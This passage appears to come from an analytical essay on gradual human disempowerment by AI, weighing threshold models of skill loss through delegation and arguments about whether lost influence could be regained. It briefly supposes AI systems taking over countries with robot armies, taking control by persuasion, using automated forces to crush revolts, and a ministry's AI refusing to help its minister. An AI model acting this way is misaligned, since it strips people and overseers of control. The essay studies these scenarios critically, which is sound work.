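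The year 2035 marks when the gradually falling chance of staying below 2°C crosses a chosen threshold. The chance is 67% if the world starts moderate mitigation in 2035 and 47% if it starts in 2040, so each year of delay lowers it by about four percentage points. Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote the paper, hoped that "having a deadline" might give politicians a sense of urgency, according to a press release on idw (2018), a science news service. But a politician who took the deadline literally could also conclude that there was no point in starting in 2036, although the chance of success would still be well above one half.

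Dijkstra and his colleagues could calculate that slope because temperature is measurable and they had dozens of detailed climate simulations to fit their model to. Gradual-failure stories have no agreed scale for influence and no such simulations, so a writer who gives a year for the point of no return has usually chosen the actor, the action and the cut-off without saying so. Feedback between the causes of the decline may also produce a real edge instead of a slope, as the retirement of the last teacher did in the invented country.

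## Whether a gradual decline contains a hidden threshold

The decline in a gradual-failure story could be smooth throughout, like the decline in the chance of staying below 2°C, or it could contain a threshold, like the retirement of the invented country's last teacher.

There are two possible reasons why no moment stands out in these stories. "Losing control" may be a vague expression, like "going bald", in which case there is no exact moment to find, even with more data. Or there may be an exact moment that nobody has seen, which more data might reveal.

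### One grain at a time

The standard puzzle about vague words is the sorites paradox, which usually goes back to the Greek philosopher Eubulides and takes its name from the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives it in this form:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
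- The same step repeats up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
- Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

Every premise looks true, because one grain never seems to make the difference, and yet the conclusion is false.

The same argument applies to a country that automates its government. Suppose the government makes a thousand kinds of decision, and people make all of them. If people govern the country when they make some number of these decisions, it seems they still govern it when they make one fewer. Repeating this step a thousand times leads to the absurd conclusion that people govern a country in which they decide nothing.

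The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes an everyday version, the "mañana paradox", in which an unwelcome task could always be done just as well tomorrow. The parliament that put off training its reserve of officials could have reasoned this way every week.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Epistemicists think one of the "if" premises is false. On their view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, but we can't discover it because it depends in an unknowably complicated way on how everybody uses the word. Supervaluationists think we could make "heap" precise in many acceptable ways. Each way has a cut-off, so it is true that there is a cut-off somewhere, but no particular number is the cut-off. Degree theorists say "this is a heap" can be partly true and becomes slightly truer with each added grain. Contextualists think our standard shifts as we go along, so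 we never judge two neighbouring piles differently while comparing them. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought logic doesn't apply to vague words at all.

### Clear cases at both ends

A country can lose control even if nobody can say when it did. The paradox does not show otherwise, because its reasoning also works backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one away never makes the difference, then a single grain makes a heap. The same reasoning thus leads to two opposite absurdities, which is a good reason to distrust it and keep the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example that a one-day-old is a child and a person 36,500 days old is not, although no birthday in between seems to end childhood overnight. Similarly, the invented country governed itself in year 1 and did not in year 15, even if "governed itself" has no exact last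 day.

People can still choose a boundary for a vague concept. Many laws treat people as adults at eighteen because courts need a rule, and a forecaster can likewise put the point of no return where recoverability, the best chance of recovery that any available action offers, falls below 10%. Although nothing special happens at 10%, we can judge the choice by how simple and useful it is.

Even the exact boundary that epistemicists believe in would be of little use to a government. If they are right, one particular law took the country from "in control" to "not in control", but the next day would have gone much the same if "control" had meant something slightly different. A hidden threshold is instead a boundary in how a system behaves, so crossing it changes what happens next however we define "control".

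The entry on vagueness distinguishes absolute borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle, from relative ones, which we can't settle with current methods. The two are easy to confuse. Detectives once couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. The entry also gives the example of a snake's tail, which seems to have no definite starting point but begins where the ribs end. Someone who declares the end of human control to be as vague as a heap may likewise be giving up too early on something that could be measured.

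### A canoe

A canoe on calm water will stay by itself in two positions, upright and upside down, which are its stable states. If a paddler leans out a little and then sits back, the canoe rights itself. All the tilts from which it rights itself form the basin of attraction of the upright state. Beyond some angle, the canoe is in the other basin and rolls over.

If someone capsizes a boat by leaning out too far, sitting back up won't right it. This is hysteresis, the property of a system that does not return to its old state when the cause of the change is removed. A tyre with a slow puncture doesn't have this property, because it loses pressure steadily and, once the hole is patched, a pump can reinflate it from any pressure.

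The angle at which the canoe tips can change without anybody noticing. If the paddlers pile their luggage high, the angle might shrink from 30 degrees to 10, but on calm water the canoe floats as before. A wave that once would only have rocked the canoe can now capsize it. The wave corresponds to the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story, and the luggage to the years of earlier damage.

Hysteresis is a weaker condition than irreversibility. Once a canoe passes its tipping angle, removing whatever tipped it is not enough to right it, but two swimmers or another boat can still do so. Whether the paddlers have passed their point of no return therefore depends on how well they swim and who is nearby.

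To show that a society's gradual loss of human influence contains a hidden threshold, someone has to describe what would drive further losses after the first one.

### Threats that weaken the response to them

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, propose one kind of push. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat reduces its victim's capacity to respond to it, which lets it do more damage. Their main example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang frightens witnesses, bribes officers and gets a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, all without overpowering the police in a battle. Each success makes the next one easier.

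*Disempowerment spirals* tries to answer a common objection to gradual-failure stories, that people would surely stop things if they got bad enough. It divides the ability to stop something into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. A spiral may damage mainly one of these. Depression makes it harder for people to judge what help is available, a cult makes its members financially dependent, and political polarisation destroys the trust that people need to act together. The invented country had mainly lost the ability to implement. In year 15 its parliament could see the problem and agree on a remedy, but nobody could carry it out.

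The damage is usually broad. HIV weakens the whole immune system, and the patient then dies of an infection that would otherwise have been minor. If AI left a society unable to reason or coordinate well, a financial crisis or an epidemic might likewise bring it down, and historians might never connect the collapse to AI.

The spiral has a critical threshold, after which the victim can't regain control without outside help. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think we will rarely be able to say where it was, but that it typically comes well before the final harm. At that point people still have a good deal of power, but less than the growing amount they would need to contain the problem. For example, a city with 500 honest police officers may be past the threshold if a gang has grown so large that breaking it would take 600, even though the streets still look well policed.

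One spiral can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, there could be one point after which nobody can limit the spread, another after which the economy suffers permanent damage, a third after which key institutions are gone, and a fourth after which humanity dies out. This is another reason to say which loss a date refers to. In year 12, a country might lose the ability to run its courts by hand, and in year 30, the ability to replace its government.

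Self-reinforcement alone does not produce a threshold, though, because losses keep growing only if the feedback is strong enough. Suppose that losing 10 skilled officials leads to mistakes that drive away 5 more, whose absence drives away 2 or 3 more, and so on. The losses add up to only about 20 and then stop. If each round were instead 20% larger than the last, the losses would run 10, 12, 14.4 and upwards until nobody was left. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this, and their examples don't measure the strength of the feedback. They also leave open how much alarm at visible damage would strengthen the response.

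### Capability and delegation

A formal model can at least show how strong the feedback has to be. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built one with two quantities. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first part is learning, which is faster if people already have some skill (H + e), still have something to learn (1 − H), and do more of the tasks themselves (1 − D). The second part is forgetting, which is faster the more skill people have to lose and the more they delegate. In the main simulations the learning rate a is 0.05 per time step and the forgetting rate b is 0.03. The small number e, usually 0.01, lets people relearn a skill that has disappeared completely.

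At H = 0.5, people who delegate nothing gain about 0.013 in the next step, and people who delegate everything lose 0.015.

Delegation also changes, at the rate

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [g(K − H) + pD]

where K is the AI's capability on the same scale. If the AI is better than people, they delegate more, at a speed that depends on g. They also copy each other, with a strength p, so delegation spreads faster the more common it is. Both g and p are 0.5 in the simulations.

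As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no capability and delegate everything. Between them is an unstable balance point, from which a small push can send the system towards either state. The boundary between the starting conditions that lead to each state runs through this point. As AI improves, the balance point moves towards the state of full capability and reaches it when K equals 1. From then on, complete dependence is the only stable state.

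With K at 0.85, the balance point is at about H = 0.94 and D = 0.09. A population that starts with H at 0.8 and delegates 10% of its tasks is on the wrong side of the boundary, so in the equations it ends up with no capability. But for about ten steps its capability rises, from 0.80 to 0.83, because people still learn more than they forget. Anyone who tracked only capability during that time would report an improvement. Later, delegation grows enough that people forget more than they learn, and capability falls.

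A hidden threshold in a gradual-failure story would be an exact boundary that the population has already crossed, even though the obvious measurement suggests it hasn't. Whether real societies have such a boundary is a separate question.

### The evidence for forgetting

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in four fields, using one published result for each.

| Field | Reported result | Assumed decline | Forgetting rate |
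|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | After four sessions with GPT-4, students scored 17% below a control group in an exam without it | 17% | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | After 12 weeks with AI assistance, 19 experienced doctors found 21% fewer growths without it | 21% | 0.02 per week |
| Finding one's way | Over three years, people who used GPS more had worse spatial memory (correlation −0.68) | 30% | 0.01 per month |
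| Flying | 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilot | 38% | 0.002 per month |

The colonoscopy result is closest to the evidence the model requires, because it compares the same doctors' work before and after. The school result is a gap between two groups, so the students with GPT-4 may have learned less without forgetting anything. The 30% figure is Park and colleagues' own interpretation of a correlation of −0.68, which shows that two things go together but not how large the loss is. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly all pilots would once have passed.

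Each rate was also fitted to a single number. Some rate will always match a single number, so the fits in the table don't test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge this.

Park and colleagues offer a stricter test using scores from PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives to 15-year-olds. They took 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 and used each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With a at 0.013 and b at 0.004, their model accounts for 94.6% of the variation. Two simpler models fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 adjustable numbers, compared with three here, and Park and colleagues' model scores better on a standard measure that penalises extra numbers. The comparison is somewhat generous to their model, because an equation for change also needs a starting score for each country, and these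 are included in the count of 16 but not in the count of three.

A more basic problem is that scores that fall by a few points a year can't reveal a threshold. The OECD average fell from 500 to 472 over the period, and no country's scores collapsed. Also, hardly any of these students had used an AI chatbot, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

According to Qazinform's *PISA 2025*, the OECD mathematics average fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, and reading fell by about 14, while science stayed roughly level. The model predicts a fall in mathematics, but a smaller one. If the fitted forgetting rate is per year, even students who delegated everything would have lost fewer than 6 points in three years. The stable science scores are also hard for the model to explain, because they come from the same generation of students, with the same devices. Among students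 who used AI to help them learn, moderate users did slightly better in science than rare or heavy users, though this doesn't show that AI made the difference. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that 46% of OECD students now use chatbots for learning at least once a week, so later rounds will be a better test.

Park and colleagues write that all this evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its two stable states or its threshold, and that the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. They offer one piece of preliminary support from the school study, where other students used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers and did as well as the control group in the exam. They describe these students as having recovered fully, but the students had never fallen behind. Testing for hysteresis would mean taking the AI away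 from people who had already lost a skill and checking whether the skill came back.

### Where 0.85 comes from

In the equations, the state of full capability stays stable until K reaches 1, but the threshold Park and colleagues report is about 0.85. It comes from simulations of 100 people who learn, forget and copy each other with some randomness. After 200 steps, average capability was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, and then fell steeply:

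| AI capability (K) | Average human capability (H) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The threshold is defined as the value of K at which this curve is steepest. Raising K by 0.01 there lowers capability by 0.12, which is a steep drop. But any curve that falls unevenly is steepest somewhere, so finding such a point doesn't prove that there is a sharp cutoff.

Park and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to chance, which pushes some people over the boundary early, but the starting point matters at least as much. Their simulated people start with H at about 0.8 and D at about 0.1. At K = 0.85, that is already in the basin of dependence, so they would become dependent even without randomness. In another of their calculations, which leaves out randomness, a population that starts with H at 0.95 and D at 0.02 keeps nearly all its capability at far higher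 values of K. The 0.85 threshold is therefore correct for the simulated people but doesn't apply to every population.

The level of AI capability that is dangerous depends on how much a society delegates and practises, so 0.85 does not apply to every society. One that delegates little and practises a lot could tolerate better AI than one that already delegates a tenth of its work. In the simulations, requiring more practice also helps gradually. With K at 0.9, capability ends at 0.159 without any requirement, at 0.305 if people do 20% of tasks without AI, and at 0.528 if they do 40%.

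Another difficulty is that Park and colleagues' two equations have no term for the breadth of AI's abilities. Park and colleagues sensibly say that calculators are harmless, despite being nearly perfect at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a tiny part of what people do. But if the equations were applied to calculators, with K close to 1, they would predict much the same collapse as for AI in general.

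To place actual AI systems on the scale, Park and colleagues divided each system's score by a human expert's score on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.86. By this measure, the world crossed the threshold three years before the paper appeared. A later re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam lowers its average to 0.83, just below the threshold, but GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 0.96 in April 2025.

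Exam scores are a poor measure of how much work people can hand over. GPT-4 matched the human score in the medical exam, but no hospital could have replaced its doctors with it. If we took the scores literally, we would already be past the point where capability collapses, and the threshold would be useless as a warning. Park and colleagues treat the averages as upper limits, and their threshold moves between 0.82 and 0.92 as they vary their model's settings, a range that includes both figures for GPT-4. Nobody knows how long a time step is for a whole society, so the absence of a collapse since 2023 doesn't refute their model.

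### How long it takes to relearn

The strongest claim in *The enrichment paradox* is that the loss is practically irreversible. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Learning is very slow near H = 0 because people have almost no skill to build on, and the paper puts the recovery time at around 1/(ae). With e at 0.01, that is 100/a, or 2,000 steps, the paper's figure for getting from H = 0 to H = 0.5 with all AI removed.

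The equation gives a much shorter time. With D at zero, only the learning part is left, and the time to climb from nothing to a capability of H is

t = ln[(H + e) / (e(1 − H))] / (a(1 + e))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For H = 0.5 and e = 0.01 this comes to 4.58/a. At a = 0.05 that is 92 steps, less than a twentieth of 2,000.

The longer figure applies the speed at the very bottom to the whole climb. But in the model, people learn faster once they have learned a little, so capability grows like money at compound interest. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same e, which agrees with the equation if the climb starts at H = 0.01.

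Capability recovers faster than it declines. With the standard values, complete delegation takes about 130 steps to reduce capability from 0.5 to 0.01, and practice without AI takes about 78 to restore it.

At the learning rate from the school tests, 0.013, capability takes about 350 time units to climb from zero to 0.5, which is centuries if the unit is a year. But the forgetting rate from the same tests is so low that a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4%, so nobody would have to start from zero.

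Making e a hundred times smaller, which may be more realistic for a skill that has died out, only doubles the recovery time, to 9.2/a. Recovery becomes impossible only if e is exactly zero, meaning that there are no teachers, no manuals and no way to work the skill out again. The invented country reached that point once its last teacher had retired, though engineers from a neighbouring country could still have helped by raising e above zero. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships for much the same reason.

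### Whether anyone can stop delegating

All these recovery times assume that D stays at zero. Suppose instead that K is 0.9 and people have lost all their capability. A government bans AI but soon lifts the ban, at which point people delegate only 5% of their tasks. They are still far worse than the AI, so they go back to it. Delegation passes 50% about five steps later, long before people have relearned much.

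The recovery lasts only if the ban continues until people are better than the AI, because delegation doesn't shrink by itself before then. This takes at least 135 steps when K is 0.9 and about 180 when K is 0.99. Once K reaches 1, people can never overtake the AI, so the ban would have to be permanent. Lasting loss in this model therefore depends mainly on whether people can stop delegating for long enough, and much less on whether they can relearn.

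The model makes stopping look harder than it should be, because its state of complete dependence is stable for every value of K, including zero. Real people abandon tools that don't work, but in the model, people with no skills would keep delegating everything to an AI that could do nothing, because everyone else did.

The threshold also comes from people's choices about delegation. If a law fixed D at 0.5, capability in Park and colleagues' equations would settle at about 0.41 from any starting level, so there would be no threshold to cross. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate model of skill and reliance, which has one stable outcome when delegation is fixed but can have two when people adjust their delegation to how well the AI performs. Neither model is calibrated to data, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend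 on one set of equations.

Even freely chosen delegation doesn't always create a threshold. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) adds crowding, in which AI gives each user less of an advantage as more people adopt it. The only translator in town with good software can undercut the others, but once everyone has it, that advantage is gone and a skilled human may stand out. The basic version of the model has two opposite stable states, one with AI and one without, only if the loss of skill outweighs crowding. Adoption then shows hysteresis, meaning that people give up AI only after its benefit falls well below the level at which they adopted it.

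An economist could in principle measure which effect is stronger in a given occupation, which would help to show whether skill there has a hidden threshold. But skill is only part of human influence. In all three models, people who want to delegate less can do so. In the invented country, however, parliament wanted control of the electricity back in year 15 and couldn't get it. Retraining every engineer would not have changed that, because the courts and the army ran on automated systems that ignored parliament's orders.

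## Whether lost human influence could be regained

Skilled people are useful to a parliament only if its institutions carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them, and would gradually stop serving them once they no longer needed them.

The argument has to show both that people would lose their influence and that they couldn't regain it. Its five main premises differ in how much they support each conclusion.

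| Premise | Why people would lose influence | Why they might not regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Institutions that need people less will serve them less | The old reason to serve people returns only if the need does |
| AI removes the need | Organisations replace people to keep up with rivals | Rivals would undercut anyone who rehired people |
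| Damage to one system weakens the others | Losses spread between the economy, the state and culture | The damage reaches the systems that people would use for repairs |
| Using one system to repair another shifts the burden | Not much, by itself | After each repair, more depends on fewer institutions |
| Automated forces can suppress a revolt | Not much, by itself | People lose their last resort |

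### Being needed

Kulveit summarises the argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a February 2025 post. He writes that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to the economy, to states and to cultural evolution. If human thinking stops being useful, he argues, we should expect all of these to serve people less well.

This usefulness works alongside explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. A finance minister who cares only about revenue still has a reason to pay for schools and clinics, even if voters don't demand them, because healthy, literate workers earn more and pay more tax.

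It is hard to say how much states treat people well because they are useful, since no modern state has managed without its people. The nearest cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other natural resources. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments are less attentive to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still among the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work, pay taxes and serve in its army. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but not that they could survive if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

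Critics of the paper point out that institutions also serve owners. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but still receives dividends, and companies run by AI could go on paying their human owners indefinitely. This is a serious objection, because people would then keep some influence even if nobody wanted their labour. But it relies on courts enforcing property rights and on owners actually controlling what they legally own. Control can be lost even when formal ownership remains. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent, while medieval kings had a large say in both under its predecessors.

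The critics can fairly answer that the English kings in this example lost control of taxation through open conflict. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The example is better evidence that such a loss can last. Charles II regained the throne in 1660, but after 1688 the monarchy never regained its old power over taxes, although it has remained rich and formally sovereign.

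### Cheaper than people

*Position* (2025), a version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses competition to explain how AI would remove the need for people. Companies, governments and producers of culture come under pressure to involve people less, and those that resist eventually lose out to those that don't. The same pressure could keep people from regaining influence. A company that rehired people out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals, so it would shrink, and the people it rehired would lose their jobs again.

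However, human influence would stay lost only as long as the machines could do without people. If a solar storm destroyed most of the world's data centres, anyone who could run a railway by hand would be valuable again and could ask for something in return. For people to be permanently unnecessary, AI systems would have to maintain and replace their own power stations, chip factories and mines, which requires far more than the ability to do most office work.

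People can need the machines and still have some power over them. A city that can't live without its water company, for example, may still be able to replace the company's managers. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore deny that dependence necessarily leads to disempowerment.

Another objection is that AI could warn people in time. Suppose AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. A minister thinking of automating the courts could ask whether this would leave her powerless in ten years, and choose something else if it would. She wouldn't need a treaty or public spirit, because powerful people usually want to stay powerful. If enough of them asked, some humans would remain in charge, though perhaps very few.

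Kulveit and colleagues write that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. In a later discussion, one co-author accepted that such alignment might be enough if it made cooperation easy. If cooperation stayed difficult, he thought, people might lose their influence despite knowing the danger.

There are several reasons to doubt that good advice would be enough:

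- Leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones.
- A minister who believes the warning may still prefer ten successful years to a fight she might lose.
- The ministry's AI may serve the ministry instead of the minister, and refuse to help her weaken it.
- If half the governments in an arms race accept advice to sign a treaty and the others refuse, the race continues.

Recovery also seems more likely if a few people control the AI systems than if nobody does. If fifty owners kept control, nearly everyone else would have lost their influence, but those fifty could still give it back. They might quarrel, need allies or change their minds. If nobody controlled the systems, there would be nobody to persuade to return that influence. However, AI could make the few in control much harder to remove than past rulers.

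### Whether anything pushes back

People who lose influence in one area can often defend themselves through another. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that protects employment. *Position* argues that economic power can also shape politics. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and earn more.

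Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Many systems also contain feedback that limits a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. In a society, more people may have a reason to resist a harm as it grows. Jedlička thinks that leaving this out presents people as onlookers, and he traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

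His examples of resistance include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Recent opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

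Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they might stop its development. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. If he is right, resistance could come before most of the harm.

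Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it would fail. *Position* says people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures on each system spread to the others. This explains how resistance could weaken, but doesn't show that the pressure to automate would be stronger than the opposition to it.

An invented example shows why the relative strength of the two kinds of feedback matters. Suppose 100,000 people lose their jobs to automation, and 60,000 of them start voting for restrictions on AI. The companies spend part of their new profits on persuading 40,000 supporters of restrictions to change sides. Restrictions have still gained 20,000 votes, so the next round of automation will be harder. Some years later the companies are richer and can win over 80,000 voters for every 100,000 jobs lost, so restrictions lose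 20,000 votes in each round. Both kinds of feedback are present throughout, but automation increases opposition at first and reduces it later.

Jedlička's history shows that the transition is unlikely to be calm, which is a good objection to stories in which everyone accepts it. It is weaker evidence that people could regain influence after losing it. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived. Later labour movements achieved more, but they dealt with employers who still needed workers. Most of the resistance he describes would also happen before or during the spread of AI, so it makes the loss less likely but is little evidence of whether people could reverse it.

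### Repairs that depend on fewer institutions

Suppose AI drives wages down and the state responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can buy food and housing again, but anyone whose labour nobody wants would have nothing to live on if the state stopped paying. Before AI drove wages down, someone who lost their savings to a fraud or a dishonest official could still earn a wage.

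Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. When people use the state to repair the economy, they depend more on the state. If they then rely on newspapers and public opinion to keep the state honest, they depend more on those, and by then AI may write most of what people read.

Societies nevertheless often rely heavily on single institutions, sometimes for generations. Millions of pensioners depend on a state that no longer needs their work, and their pensions are usually secure, although they also have working children and votes that count. For the loss to become permanent, the institution people rely on would also have to fail before they could shift some of that reliance to others. Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect this, because competition from AI puts pressure on every institution at once, but how quickly each would fail is uncertain.

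### An unstable middle

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that a society could stay half broken for long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media systems that maximise clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse the damage, he expected them to lose almost all control over the future.

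The claim partly challenges Kulveit and colleagues' argument and partly supports it. It implies that repairs would succeed if people started them while their AI systems were still fairly trustworthy. But it also implies that a comfortable society that had lost the power to change course would keep losing control, making recovery harder over time.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, agreed that things would end in one of the extremes but doubted that people could so easily choose the good one. AI systems that are only somewhat aligned might pursue the wrong goal when people asked them to solve alignment. People could avoid this if they could check the proposed solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful, thought it plausible that people would use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning, and somewhat expected that the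 problem of AI pursuing easily measured goals would be solved by default.

Shulman is also optimistic about politics in saying "immediately". An engineer can change what a social media system maximises without advanced AI, but the company may earn less. Better tools make repairs easier, but they don't make the people who profit from the problem want it fixed. A society could therefore stay in the middle for years, able to recover but without agreeing to do so.

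He allowed for one lasting intermediate outcome, in which several centres of power are closely matched and only some of them lose control. In his example, AI systems take over the United States and China with the help of robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. The two kinds of state then coexist.

Jedlička also criticises the claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", stressing the differences between countries. He thinks the European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, while the Communist Party's hold on China allows closer control over how AI spreads. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He thinks these societies would be more likely to follow different paths than to all decline together.

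This is a strong objection to permanence, because a country that kept control might be strong enough to help the others. In Shulman's example, though, Japan survives with an automated army, not by avoiding AI. Jedlička shows that countries regulate AI differently today, but those differences are much less certain to last through decades of economic and military competition.

### Revolt as a last resort

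A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks their refusal, particularly if they have friends or relatives in it. Automated forces would not refuse for such reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these forces could therefore take away revolution as a last resort for people whose state no longer serves them.

Of the five premises, this one best explains why a loss would last. The others explain why institutions would stop serving people and why peaceful attempts to fix them might fail, but a population that can overthrow its government could still regain its influence. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues consider violent conflict only briefly and assume that automated security would contain a revolution.

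Whether it would do so depends on military questions that nobody can answer yet. Rebels might cut an army's power supply, corrupt its software or use AI systems of their own. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo said that the outcome of a conflict with AI would depend on the balance between attack and defence, how many of the powerful systems were mostly aligned, and how willing the others were to take risks. Vanessa Kosoy suggested in the same discussion that AI might not need an army, because it could take control mainly by persuasion, and that any fighting could be mostly between humans.

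Whether influence could be regained also depends on who commands the automated forces. If they obey ministers, a popular revolt may fail, but the ministers still have influence, and an election or a cabinet dispute could change who gives the orders. Most people would have lost their influence, as in a dictatorship with unusually loyal soldiers. Everyone would lose it only if the forces followed instructions that no human could change, as the software in the invented country did.

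### Waiting until the harm is visible

Many people expect the public to act once things get bad enough. One critic of Kulveit and colleagues asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues in honour of AI. Probably nothing would, if the election was fair and the winner could carry out the programme.

In most gradual-failure stories, though, people lose their influence well before they go hungry, so a politician who warned about AI early would have little harm to point to. By the time the harm is obvious, winning an election may no longer be enough to regain that influence. *Position* adds that AI might give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour just as they stopped depending on their citizens' taxes. This could make it harder for people to coordinate, and so to resist. The process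 resembles the disempowerment spirals described earlier, in which a threat damages its victim's capacity to respond.

Some writers think that this capacity was already declining before AI became widespread. For example, they cite the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The rise is large, but it is weak evidence about politics, because people who could barely read have organised unions and revolutions.

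Jedlička cautions against concluding much from a quiet population, because revolutions often surprise everyone, including the people who take part in them. He can imagine society developing as the gradual stories describe for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out.

He doesn't claim the unrest would succeed. He writes that a government that suppresses an upheaval may strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or settle a society's path for good. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but they have never faced AI systems more intelligent than people, and he accepts that societies could lose control permanently.

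In the invented country, a mass protest in year 6 might have persuaded parliament to pay for the reserve of officials. The same protest in year 15 would have made no difference, because parliament already agreed with the protesters and nothing acted on its orders.

### Democracies that recovered

Many countries have lost democratic control over their governments and regained it. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores each country's electoral democracy every year from 0 to 1. Its researchers count a decline as an episode of autocratization, a move away from democracy, if the score falls by at least 0.1 over the whole decline.

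In *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues used these data to study "U-turns" since 1900, in which a country starts to become more democratic again soon after such a decline. About half of all declines became U-turns, as did roughly seven in ten of those in the last thirty years. About 90% of the U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or above it. These figures imply that a little under half of the declines since 1900 ended in full recovery.

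This rate of recovery is far higher than it would be if the loss were permanent. It also supports Jedlička's view that political decline can produce a response strong enough to reverse it.

But a fall of 0.1 can be mild. A country that drops from 0.85 to 0.75 may still have independent courts, a free press and an opposition that can win the next election, so its people have lost only part of their influence. Some countries also recovered with outside help, as France did when Allied armies ended the German occupation, and no such help would be available if the loss were global. A country that regains its old score may also decline again, so a U-turn doesn't prove that the recovery lasted.

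The more serious problem is that in many cases people regained influence because rulers needed them. After governing England without a parliament for eleven years, Charles I summoned one in 1640 because he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots. In 1980, strikes at the shipyard in Gdańsk forced Poland's Communist government to accept an independent trade union. The government banned the union two years later, but after more strikes in 1988 it agreed to negotiate. In Manila in 1986, soldiers changed sides or refused to fire on crowds, and President Marcos fled the Philippines.

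A state that drew its revenue from automated companies would not have needed to summon the parliament. Machines would have kept building ships through the strikes in Gdańsk, and an automated army would not have changed sides in Manila. If these recoveries were possible because states needed people's labour, taxes and military service, the record since 1900 is weak evidence that people could regain influence over states that need none of them.

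Some recoveries don't depend on such pressure. Governments often leave office because they lose an election, and their officials obey the winner out of habit or respect for the law. Those motives might survive automation if people built them into the software that replaced the officials. But it is hard to tell how much habit and respect for the law achieve by themselves, because a president who refuses to leave office also has to consider whether workers would strike and soldiers would obey.

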